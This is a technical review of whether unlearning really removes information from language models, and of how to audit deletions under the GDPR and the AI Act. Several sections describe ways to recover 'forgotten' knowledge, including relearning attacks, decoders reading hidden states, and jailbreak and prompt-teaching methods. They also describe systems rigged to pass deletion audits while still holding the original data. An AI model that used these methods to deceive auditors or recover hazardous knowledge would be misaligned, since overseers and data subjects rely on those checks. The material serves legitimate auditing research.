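An unlearned model that gives wrong answers may have lost the information or may only have stopped producing it. To distinguish the two, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained it on four-fifths of those facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help anyone guess the year of another, so any improvement on the test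 facts had to come from information still in the weights.

They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly on Llama 3 8B. For facts the model had learned in its original training, most of the information evidently survived unlearning. After retraining, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. That ratio includes lucky guesses, so if the original scored 80% on questions with four options, the unlearned model would score at least 70.4%, which is 83% of the original's margin over guessing.

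The results were different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery stayed below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but was high for RMU. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the first two methods may have removed most of what fine-tuning had added. Benchmarks like TOFU also use fine-tuned facts, so they could make a method look more thorough than it would be on ordinary knowledge.

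Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect hidden information. They taught a model birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning while changing only the second half, so the first half still held the birthdays. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test can't prove that information is gone, because if a method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

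*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) presents a later method that kept a fact hidden under this kind of retraining, while gradient ascent and two other methods did not. But the paper's case study concerns one person's year of birth, and birthdays were the only facts Deeb and Roger had trouble recovering.

Unlearned knowledge can sometimes be recovered without training on the forgotten facts, or without any training. *BLUR* (2025) describes how fine-tuning on harmless, loosely related text can bring back some of it, so a customer who adapts a model for ordinary purposes might undo the unlearning by accident. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), emphasising the right keywords in the prompt recovered some answers, about twice as many as random sampling. Prompting doesn't always work. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that after gradient-ascent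 unlearning, one model's accuracy stayed near zero when it was tested with rephrased questions, a jailbreak or five examples from the forget set, compared with 78.9% before unlearning.

### Reading the hidden states of unlearned models

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for the information in the vectors that pass between the network's layers. They first proved that these vectors can contain information that the model's output doesn't reveal. The last step of a language model turns a vector into a score for every possible token, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose two tokens have scores 2 + s and 1 + s, where s depends on a secret. The probabilities are 73% and 27% for any value of s, so the output reveals nothing about s, but anyone who reads the vector can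 find it.

The general result has two parts. Let S be the secret, R the vector, Z the next token and C the text so far. The secret shifts the vector along some direction by an amount μ, on top of random noise with variance τ². Then

> information about S in R ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)
>
> information about S in Z, given C ≤ ε²·Var(μ)

N measures how widely μ varies, and ε measures how strongly that direction affects the output step. If N is 15 times τ², the vector contains at least 2 bits of information about the secret, as much as a choice among four equally likely answers. Setting ε to zero removes all of this information from the output but leaves it intact in the vector. The proof shows that information can be hidden this way, but it doesn't show that any particular method does so.

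The researchers trained a separate decoder for each layer. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's own output step and learned to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's vectors. The researchers trained it on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the other 20%. It could write out a full answer, unlike a probe that picks from a few options. They did this for TOFU, news articles from the MUSE benchmark, and questions about biological weapons from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

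With almost every method, the decoders recovered more information from the middle or later layers than appeared in the model's answers. For example, when asked what year a television presenter had hosted a particular party, the model answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. RMU had done well in earlier work that used multiple-choice probes, but it did much worse against decoders that wrote full answers.

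These results are good evidence that information can remain readable even when a model answers wrongly, but they don't show how much of it unlearning failed to remove. The decoders were trained on hundreds of answers from the same collection, and the 400 TOFU questions concern only 20 authors, so a decoder could learn about an author from one question and use that on another. The results don't include a decoder trained on a model that never had the data, so the score that true removal would give is unknown.

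The proposed fix, called PARS, makes the decoders part of the training. At each stage, decoders at several layers learn to extract the forgotten text, and the model then changes so that they fail:

> minimise L(forget) + α·L(retain) − β·(average loss of the best decoders)

The table shows results on the news articles before and after a "relearning" attack, which fine-tunes the model for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten text. Scores measure word overlap with the correct text. SAM is a version of NPO designed to withstand relearning.

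| Method | Reciting articles | Reciting, after relearning | Answering questions | Answering, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 56.3 | | 63.7 | |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS resisted relearning best, but by less than the paper claims. The paper's text reports an improvement over SAM of 61% for reciting and 19% for answering questions, but the scores in its table give 35% and 10%. Relearning also taught the models new material besides restoring the old. After relearning, the model unlearned with SimNPO scored higher than the original model, which would be impossible if relearning had only uncovered what was there before. Deeb and Roger's design avoids this problem by testing on facts that the retraining left out.

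On TOFU, PARS reduced the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers was correct from 84.3% to 73.7%, so repeated sampling still exposed most of the facts. PARS also lowered a standard memorisation score from −1.8 to −104.6, while no other method went below −6.3. Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower as better, but such an extreme score could itself reveal to an attacker that someone had asked for the text to be removed, since a model that had never read it would presumably have an ordinary score.

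### Passing behavioural tests with the original model

A service can also score well on tests of its answers while still using the original weights, with all the data in them. Tiwary and colleagues built such a system while trying to give users evidence that data had been deleted.

As evidence of unlearning, the provider takes the log probability of each token in an answer under the original model, subtracts the log probability under the unlearned model, and averages the differences over the answer. This gap should be large for deleted data and near zero for everything else. Where a method left too small a gap for deleted data, further training widened it to a target of 6, which makes a typical token of a deleted answer about 400 times less likely.

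An unlearned model with such a gap behaves oddly on the deleted topics, and outsiders may notice. The second stage therefore has the original model write each reply. If the gap for that reply is too large, the program rejects the reply and has the original model try again without the words in the rejected draft. Average scores for forgetting and for retained knowledge rose from about 0.75 to 0.90.

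This is a filter on the output of a model that still has the data. It may be a good way to stop a service from repeating something, but anyone who obtained the original weights would have everything the user asked the provider to delete. The provider also needs the original model to compute the gap that serves as evidence.

### Facts that return through the context

All these methods change only the weights, so a forgotten biography re-enters the model's state whenever a user, a search result or an agent's memory puts it into the prompt. A model retrained without the biography, if given it in the prompt, would answer questions about it as easily as about any other new document.

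Approximate unlearning often damages a model's ability to use information in its prompt. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, asked unlearned models about TOFU's fictional authors with the correct answer in the prompt. All six methods they tested on Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B made the models worse at using that answer. On Gemma, the score was 0.81 out of 1 after NPO. After RMU it was zero, and the model wrote strings of meaningless syllables.

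The model's failure to use the pasted text doesn't protect that text, which remains in the cache. The failure suggests that unlearning has missed its own standard, since a model that had never learned about these authors would read the answer from the text. It could also be a serious nuisance for someone who wants a company to remove their records from its model's weights but still wants to discuss those records with the model.

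Peng and colleagues fixed most of the damage by adding a loss term that keeps the model's output close to the original model's when the prompt contains the answer. On Gemma, the score with the answer in the prompt rose to 0.99 for RMU and 0.98 for NPO. Without the answer, RMU's score hardly changed (0.00 to 0.01), but NPO's rose from 0.19 to 0.25, so some of the unlearning was undone.

### Whether unlearning can keep a model from dangerous topics

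Some developers want to use unlearning to make a model incapable of helping with, for example, biological weapons. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that unlearning alone can't do this, because a user can teach the model the missing concept in the prompt.

The paper's example is a model that has to forget tigers. The model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer removes "tiger" perfectly. If a user then describes a big striped cat under a new name, the model can reason about the animal because it still knows every part of the description. The developer could also remove "striped", but then the model would no longer understand zebras. Similarly, when the knowledge to be removed is dangerous, its parts are ordinary chemistry that students need.

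A model that never had the data can still learn from its prompt, and by definition no unlearning method can do better than that model, so the argument applies even to a perfect method. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need filters on prompts and replies, though they acknowledge that filters have limits too. For instance, a user can split a dangerous question into harmless ones. They reasonably exclude privacy from the argument, since someone who types a person's address into a prompt already has it.

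How much this matters in practice depends on how much the user has to supply. A model that needs the whole recipe in the prompt adds little, but if it can work out the rest from a short description, unlearning has achieved very little. Shumailov and colleagues report no experiments, so they don't show which case is more common for real hazards. Deeb and Roger suggest that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, which could serve as a partial reply.

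Later experiments have not settled the dispute. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, five examples failed to revive the knowledge, but this is weak counterevidence because the examples were other items from the forget set and didn't explain the missing concept. The failure could also have come from gradient ascent, which Peng and colleagues found can ruin a model's ability to use its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) comes closer to the ideal case because it trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from the start on data without hazardous documents. Adding a further safeguard after training improved the models' resistance to attacks through the prompt, which suggests that filtering the data had not fully prevented such attacks, as the argument predicts.

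### Unlearning through the prompt

A prompt can also make a model behave as if it had forgotten something. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposed this for customers who can query a model but can't change its weights.

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to rate people's finances, and one training record rates Alice, who has a net worth of 30K and zip code 1010, as "positive". The company starts every prompt with that record but changes its rating, for example to "neutral". It then adds two to six other records with their correct ratings, so that the false one doesn't distort the model's other answers, followed by the new question. The company wants to lower the model's confidence about Alice to what it would have been without her record.

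The researchers tested this with a membership attack, which uses a model's confidence to guess whether an example was in its training data. They set the attack's false alarm rate to 1%, so random guessing would also catch 1% of the deleted examples. On a question-answering task with ten deletions, the attack caught 2.5% before the prompt method was applied and 1.4% after. Accuracy on other questions fell from 72.2% to 60.3%. In the main tests, which were mostly text classification, the prompt method hid deleted examples from the attack better than gradient ascent did in 14 of 16 comparisons. Gradient ascent kept accuracy on other text higher when there were few deletions, but the gap narrowed at ten, and at 20 its accuracy fell sharply while the prompt method's held steady. The prompt method needed the changed label, and it worked less well with a random record in place of the deleted one.

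*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that the method produces wrong outputs instead of forgetting, and that classification tests reveal little about knowledge. The first objection is a little unfair, since the method aimed for the confidence of a model never trained on the record and used correct examples to prevent overcorrection. The question-answering results make the second objection less serious.

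A larger problem is that the method removes nothing from the weights. Anyone who sends a question without the special prompt gets the model's original behaviour. The company must also keep Alice's record to "forget" it, and each request writes her details into the attention cache again. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether an attacker could extract the prompt. They describe the method as a patch to use until an updated model is ready. It is sensible for that purpose, but it can't support a claim that Alice's data is gone.

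### A reasoning trace mistaken for a hidden memory

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace is part of the context, so the model can copy from it. This makes it hard to tell whether an answer came directly from the weights or from text the model had just written.

*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested unlearning with 60 invented authors, each given a "canary", a distinctive phrase that researchers could recognise later. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to recite an author's biography in its trace and then give it as the answer. They then applied the unlearning method NPO to the answers only. To test the result, they prompted the model with the first six words of a canary and checked whether the whole phrase appeared in the trace and in the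 answer.

After unlearning, the phrase appeared in 83% of traces but only 60% of answers. The researchers tested whether an auditor could treat this gap of 23 percentage points as the size of a hidden memory that the answers no longer show. They kept the weights fixed and replaced the model's trace with a short sentence that didn't contain the phrase, or with nothing. They did this for two models that differed only in the random seed used in training.

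| Trace before the answer | Phrase in the answer, first model | Phrase in the answer, second model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 60% | 68% |
| A short neutral sentence | 37% | 100% |
| Empty | 20% | 98% |

In the first model, replacing the trace lowered the answer rate by 23 points, exactly the amount that had been attributed to hidden memory. Some of its correct answers therefore depended on text in the context, and an auditor who counted them as direct recall from the weights would have mistaken state for stored knowledge. In the second model, the same replacement restored nearly every phrase, so the weights had kept almost everything and the model's own trace had been interfering with recall.

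The researchers correctly conclude that the gap between trace and answer neither proves nor rules out a memory in the weights. But the experiment does show that some information remained there, because the prompt contained only six words of each phrase and the model must have completed it from its weights, whether in the trace or in the answer. The gap can't measure how much remained. In 12 of the 14 cases where the phrase appeared only in the trace, the answer repeated the six words and stopped, which suggests that NPO had mainly taught the model to end its answers early.

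The measurement also depends on the software that separates the trace from the answer. At least 60% of the outputs from a second type of model, based on Llama, lacked the marker that ends the trace. The software then treated the trace as empty, and the gap was −92 points. Treating the same outputs as all trace and no answer gave a gap of +92 points.

These were small experiments with invented facts, and the unlearning was too crude to use in practice. It reduced the first model's accuracy on general knowledge from 72% to 47%. Still, supplying a fixed trace takes only one more run per question and would expose this kind of error in other studies.

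### Recurrent and hybrid models

Deeb and Roger, Reisizadeh and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues all tested transformers. Their methods would run on a recurrent model with little change, since gradient ascent and NPO need only the output probabilities, and RMU needs only a layer's vectors. But we can't tell from results on transformers whether these methods would remove more or less from a recurrent model.

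The direct evidence on fact editing is that Sen Sharma and colleagues successfully edited facts in a Mamba model. A successful edit shows that the model gives the new answer, but the old one may remain. Xu and colleagues count editing as removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old fact. The evidence also comes from one model without attention layers, so it is weak evidence about the large hybrids now in use.

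Unlearning may have different effects in a recurrent layer, because the weights there also determine what the model writes into its state and how quickly that fades. Altering them to remove one topic could therefore change how well the model remembers a conversation about another. Peng and colleagues' test, with the answer placed earlier in the context, would detect some of this damage. Running it on a hybrid model with only the attention cache or only the recurrent state available would help show which kind of layer was responsible.

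Changing the weights also leaves in place any cache or recurrent state that a service computed with the old weights and saved. Sen Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that a model retrieves facts about a person while it processes the person's name. A saved state for a text that merely names someone could therefore contain a fact that was never in the text and is no longer in the weights. An operator who installs an unlearned model should discard every cache and saved state that the old model produced.

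## How to audit a system whose behaviour depends on its history

Auditors often test a model by loading its released weights, starting it with an empty context and asking a set of questions. This shows how the model behaves from one starting state. A deployed copy may be thousands of tokens into a conversation, with notes and tool results that the auditor's copy never processed.

Audits that always start from a fresh state can miss behaviour, as the earlier two-weight model shows. Given an input of 1, the model outputs yes whenever its state is above 0.4. An auditor who always starts it at 0 will get a no for that input every time.

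Longer test texts help, since each one takes the model to a different state. But a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens allows 2^15,000 different texts of 1,000 tokens, so an auditor can only sample them. The sample should resemble real use, with long sessions, changes of subject and retrieved documents. Even a very good sample doesn't show what a particular user's session still holds.

### What an audit has to record

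An audit is repeatable if someone else can rebuild the same state and get the same scores. Auditing an assistant with tools and long-term memory requires fixing more conditions than Ramesh's comparisons did.

| What to fix or record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Weights, with a hash of each file | A provider can change a model without changing its name |
| Buffers, and how the developer produced them | Models with the same weights can give different answers |
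| Tokenizer and the exact token sequence | Removing a sentence can change how the text around it splits into tokens |
| Number format, software, hardware and prefill chunks | Rounding can look like leftover information |
| Attention cache, including hidden or dropped entries | The text alone doesn't show which entries the model can read |
| Recurrent states and convolution buffers | A partial copy gives a different continuation |
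| Position counters | The model may treat the next token as if it were elsewhere in the text |
| Saved states and server-side caches | A later request may load one from before the deletion |
| Memory store, search index and retrieval settings | The same question can retrieve different records |
| Tool results, as the model received them | A web page or an inbox can change between runs |
| Operator's instructions, sampling settings and random seed | Two identical sessions can differ by chance |

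An auditor who uses one number format for the edited session and another for the reference could mistake rounding for a trace of the record, or miss a real trace. Ramesh ran Kimi Linear with 16-bit and 8-bit weights and measured the average log probability of the deleted code after masking and subtraction, relative to each version's own never-stored state. The results for the two formats differed by 0.031 per token, more than the entire signal of 0.018 left after this treatment in the main test.

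In the Qwen tests, Ramesh also checked that the text split into the same tokens whether the program processed it whole or in segments. Without this check, an edited session and its reference could contain the same words but different tokens.

### Identical weights, different buffers

Many image networks use the running mean and variance in their buffers for batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each signal becomes

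> (signal − stored mean) / stored standard deviation

With a stored mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, a signal of 6 is normalised to 1. If the stored mean is 5, the same signal becomes 0.5, although no trained weight has changed.

Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, tested how much this affects published claims about unlearning. They collected 263 released image models whose published accuracy they could reproduce. They then recomputed the buffers from data the models were supposed to retain, without changing any trained weight. For 221 of them, they did this ten times with different samples, and counted a model as changed only if its accuracy on the removed data rose by more than 1.2 percentage points all ten times. A model whose typical change was exactly 1.2 points would meet this standard by chance about one time in a thousand.

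By this standard, 47 models changed, by a median of 2.2 points. One unlearning method's average change was small enough to count as zero, yet eight of its 45 models changed by more than the margin. An auditor therefore has to test the particular model file, because a result for the method may not apply to it.

Out-of-date buffers explain this result better than leftover information about the removed images does. Unlearning had changed the weights, but the old buffers still described signals from earlier weights. To test for leftover information, Shen and Li replaced retained images in the sample with removed ones. This changed accuracy on the removed data by only 0.015 points on average, or 0.057 when the sample included every removed image. They also trained pairs of models with identical weights, in which only one of each pair had kept updating its buffers. Test accuracy within these pairs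 differed by 9.5 to 75.8 points.

The effect on published verdicts was much smaller. A model passes one benchmark if its accuracy on removed images is within 5 points of its accuracy on test images. For one model, this gap rose from 4.1 to 5.7 points when Shen and Li recomputed the buffers, so the model failed instead of passing. Across both collections, 12 verdicts changed. Four of these changes were larger than those recomputation causes in models from which nothing has been removed, and only two passed every check, including all ten recomputations. Shen and Li also trained 45 more models to be close to the pass mark. Recomputing the buffers changed the accuracy of 20 of them but didn't change any verdicts.

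Shen and Li describe their recomputation as a second reasonable convention, not a correction. If the verdict changes, that shows only that the result depended on a choice nobody had recorded. They also draw no conclusion about language models, which generally use normalization that stores no running statistics. They found 19 unlearning papers that compared batch-normalized networks with retrained ones, and only four of these mentioned the stored statistics.

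### Four kinds of evidence that information is gone

The table lists four kinds of evidence after a deletion, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Access needed | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer gives the item | Ordinary questions | Other phrasings, and effects that never appear as a direct answer |
| A tester who knows the item can't detect it | The item, probability scores, and similar sessions that never contained it | Other questions, and attackers who adapt their questions |
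| A probe can't decode it | The internal arrays and many labelled examples | A better probe, or a form of the information that the probe can't read |
| The state equals the never-stored state | The surviving text, the internal arrays and a reference run | Other stores, later messages that repeat the item, and actions already taken |

On Kimi Linear, masking passed the weakest test, which checks direct answers, but failed the next one. Even the pass is less certain than it seems, because when none of 40 sessions returns the deleted item, the usual 95% interval still includes a true rate of up to 8.8%.

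For the informed test, the auditor has to decide how high a score must be to count as a detection. Ramesh set this threshold from sessions that had never contained the record. With m such sessions and an acceptable false alarm rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

> k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 40 clean sessions and a false alarm rate of 5%, k is 39. At a rate of 1%, k is 41, but there are only 40 scores, so Ramesh's rule makes the threshold infinite and every deletion passes. A 1% rate requires at least 99 clean sessions. An audit report should therefore state how many clean sessions the audit used, since a rate that sounds strict may mean that no deletion could have failed the test.

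The order of the two middle rows is approximate. A probe reads the arrays directly, so it may find information that no question reveals. But Fu and colleagues' probes missed many response rules that the model was following, so a failed probe can be weaker evidence than a failed informed test. An auditor with access to the arrays should try both. Ramesh compared states without training a probe, so those experiments don't show what a probe would find after masking or subtraction.

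A session that passes the state-equality test also passes the other three. If the edited session and one that never contained the item have the same weights, the same arithmetic and the same state in every part, every later input gives the same scores in both, so no question or probe can distinguish them.

The match applies only to the parts of the state that the auditor compares. Ramesh excluded unused cache space, which the model doesn't read. Old values can remain there, so the auditor needs a separate check for whether someone who copies the machine's memory could recover them.

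State comparison also has a privacy advantage over the informed test. The reference run uses only the remaining text, so the operator can destroy the deleted statement before running it, whereas for the informed test someone has to keep the statement at least until the test is over.

### When one test passes and another fails

An auditor can't assume that a good result on one measure implies a good result on another. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves this for two common measures of what a model has retained from training. Counterfactual memorization is the average difference between a model's score on a record when that record was in the training data and its score when another record took its place. Extraction is the chance that someone who doesn't know a secret can get the model to reveal it.

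Suppose a secret code has four tokens, each with 16 possible values. A model trained on the code narrows each token to four equally likely values, so it gives each correct token a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/16. Memorization is the difference, 0.1875, which is easy to measure. But 4⁴ = 256 codes still fit, so someone allowed 16 guesses would find the right one only 6.25% of the time. An audit can therefore detect that the model has memorized something about the code even though the code can rarely be extracted. Che and colleagues trained a small transformer on data of this kind and measured a memorization score of 0.187.

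The opposite failure, in which an audit misses information the model retains, is more worrying. Che and colleagues planted two secrets in each of two language models of about 1.5 billion parameters, then applied unlearning until a test of the kind used in practice indicated that the model had forgotten both. The model produced one secret in only 2% to 12% of attempts, but it produced the other in 81% to 100% of attempts when someone asked in a way the test had not tried. None of the practical audits they compared caught every planted leak.

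Che and colleagues set up these cases deliberately, and hiding the secret required control over the model's training. Their results don't show how often ordinary training has this effect. They matter most to an auditor with reason to distrust the developer, since a developer who knows the test can prepare a model that passes it. The results concern weights, but the same caution applies to session state.

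A test can also fail because the secret is easy to guess. If an attacker may make m guesses and the auditor wants guessing alone to succeed at most a fraction τ of the time, a randomly chosen secret needs at least

> log₂(m / τ) bits

If a system gets one guess and its chance of being right by luck must be at most 1%, the information being tested needs about 6.6 bits of entropy. A diagnosis chosen at random from four equally likely possibilities has only 2 bits, so a system that has completely forgotten it can still guess it correctly a quarter of the time. A random six-digit code has almost 20 bits.

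Training a model with differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the result. It raises the threshold by 1.44ε bits, where a larger ε means a looser limit. In one test with ε = 4 and a 10% limit on success, the threshold was 9.1 bits. Guessing without access to the trained model reproduced 32.1% of the planted secrets below the threshold and none of the 39 above it. Auditors should therefore test a deletion procedure with random codes, and compare any answer about a real diagnosis with the answer from a clean session.

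### An example audit after a deletion request

Suppose a hospital runs its own assistant on Qwen3.5-9B, with a memory store and access to patient files. In the 3,000-token conversation described earlier, the pneumonia diagnosis is at tokens 1,001 to 1,020, and the system saves its state every 528 tokens. The physician asks the hospital to delete the diagnosis. The hospital's auditor could proceed as follows.

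1. Agree on what to delete. A search for "pneumonia" would miss a later reply that recommends antibiotics because of the diagnosis, so a person has to read the rest of the conversation. The physician then decides whether such replies should go too. In this example, they stay.
2. Pause the session and list every copy, using the inventory. The pause also prevents the assistant from saving a new note about the diagnosis during the audit.
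3. Check that the tests can detect the diagnosis while it is still there. Ramesh required a record to raise the log probability of its code by at least 0.05 per token and to put the code's first token among the ten most likely. If a test can't find the diagnosis before deletion, failing to find it afterward means nothing.
4. Delete the message, any memory notes and summaries that came from it, and their search entries. Also discard the four saved states that include the diagnosis and the attention cache entries from that point on.
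5. Restore the state saved at token 528 and process the surviving text after it. This comes to 472 tokens before the diagnosis and 1,980 after it, or 2,452 in all. At the prefill speed Wang and Wang measured for this model, that takes about 0.13 seconds.
6. Build a reference by processing all 2,980 surviving tokens from an empty state, with the same chunk boundaries. Compare every attention cache, recurrent state, convolution buffer and position counter, and the scores for the next token.
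7. Question the edited session about the diagnosis, directly and indirectly, and about symptoms it should still remember. Repeat the questions in a new session, with the memory store and patient files available and then without them.
8. After the server's caches should have expired, check that the old entries are gone. Then destroy the auditor's own copy of the diagnosis.

The results of steps 6 and 7 help locate a failure. If the states match but the assistant still mentions pneumonia, replay has worked and the information comes from somewhere else. The auditor can ask the reference session the same question with the memory store and patient files turned off. If the assistant still mentions pneumonia there, the model is probably inferring it from the symptoms or reading it in a surviving reply. If it doesn't, the likely source is a memory note or patient file. If only the recurrent states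 differ, the program may have restored the wrong state. Very small differences throughout the arrays suggest that the two runs used different chunks or rounding.

One successful deletion is weak evidence that the procedure is reliable. The hospital can test it on invented conversations with random codes, which puts no patient data at risk. If the states match in all 40 conversations, the true success rate could still be as low as 91.2%. Ramesh's result of 80 out of 80 raises the lower limit to 95.4%. These figures apply only to conversations like the ones tested, so the tests should include long sessions and later messages that refer back to the deleted one.

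If the assistant instead used a closed commercial model, the hospital could delete its own records and question the model using the edited conversation. It might also get some probability scores. It couldn't compare the model's states or inspect the provider's caches, so it would have to rely on the provider's retention terms for the copies in those caches.

### What European law covers

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, as adopted in 2016, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example when the organization no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. In the hospital example, this right belongs to the patient, not to the physician who typed the diagnosis. The right has exceptions, including one for data that another law requires an organization to keep. A hospital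 may have to keep its official medical record but not have the same reason to keep the assistant's copy.

Article 17 covers personal data and doesn't mention caches, recurrent states or session memory, so it applies to them only if they contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, has addressed a similar question about weights. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model can "absorb" personal data in its parameters even if nobody designed it to reveal them. A developer can treat such a model as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, both from the weights and from the model's answers, by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

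The opinion's test for anonymity covers what a model has retained from training. Its description of a model lists layers, weights and operations, but not the caches or states that build up during use. But the EDPB states that the GDPR applies to personal data collected while a model is in use, even if the model itself is anonymous. It also treats information as personal when it is encoded in a form that only software can read. By that reasoning, an attention cache from which someone can reconstruct a patient's conversation would very likely count as personal data, and a recurrent state that reveals the diagnosis probably would too. This is an inference from the general rule, because the opinion has no test for either.

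The EDPB cautions that passing tests based on known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It also expects developers to document who tested a model, when, how and with what results. If the authorities can't confirm that a developer took effective measures to make a model anonymous, they can find a failure of accountability without extracting anyone's data themselves. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists fines, temporary limits on processing and orders to erase data among the authorities' possible measures.

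The EU's AI Act focuses instead on records of what a system did. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. These include certain products and systems for listed uses, such as remote biometric identification. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in operation. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 12 lists specific log contents, such as the times of each use and the input data that led to a match. Article 12 doesn't mention caches, recurrent states or session memory, so a system could apparently comply without recording enough to rebuild its state.

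These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendments left the wording of Article 12 unchanged. They also confirm that, with limited exceptions, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR.

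### Logs that preserve what someone asked to delete

A log detailed enough to reproduce a session can also be used to recover a deleted statement. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. If the hospital deletes the diagnosis from its assistant but keeps such a log, anyone with access to the log can read the diagnosis or use the logged text to rebuild the old cache and recurrent state.

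The law does not fully resolve this conflict. Article 19 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data that another law requires an organization to keep. Each rule therefore makes an exception for the other, and neither specifies what should happen to a single sentence in a log. The July 2026 amendments could increase the pressure to keep data, because they let the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain whatever it considers necessary to check compliance.

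An operator can avoid much of the conflict by keeping proof of the deletion without the deleted text. The record can include who authorised the request, the position and length of the deleted passage, the software and model versions, which saved states the operator discarded, and whether the final state matched the reference. Ramesh recommends authenticated permission for each deletion and logs that reveal tampering. The record should not include an ordinary hash of the deleted statement, because a short statement has few likely versions and someone could hash each one to find the match.

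With this record and the surviving conversation, another auditor can repeat the state comparison but not the informed test, which requires the diagnosis. A later investigation may also need the diagnosis, for example if the assistant recommended antibiotics because of it and the patient had a severe reaction. The hospital could keep the full text for a fixed period in a restricted archive that the assistant can't search. That may be justified, but the hospital would have to tell the patient that it has removed the diagnosis from the assistant but still holds a copy.
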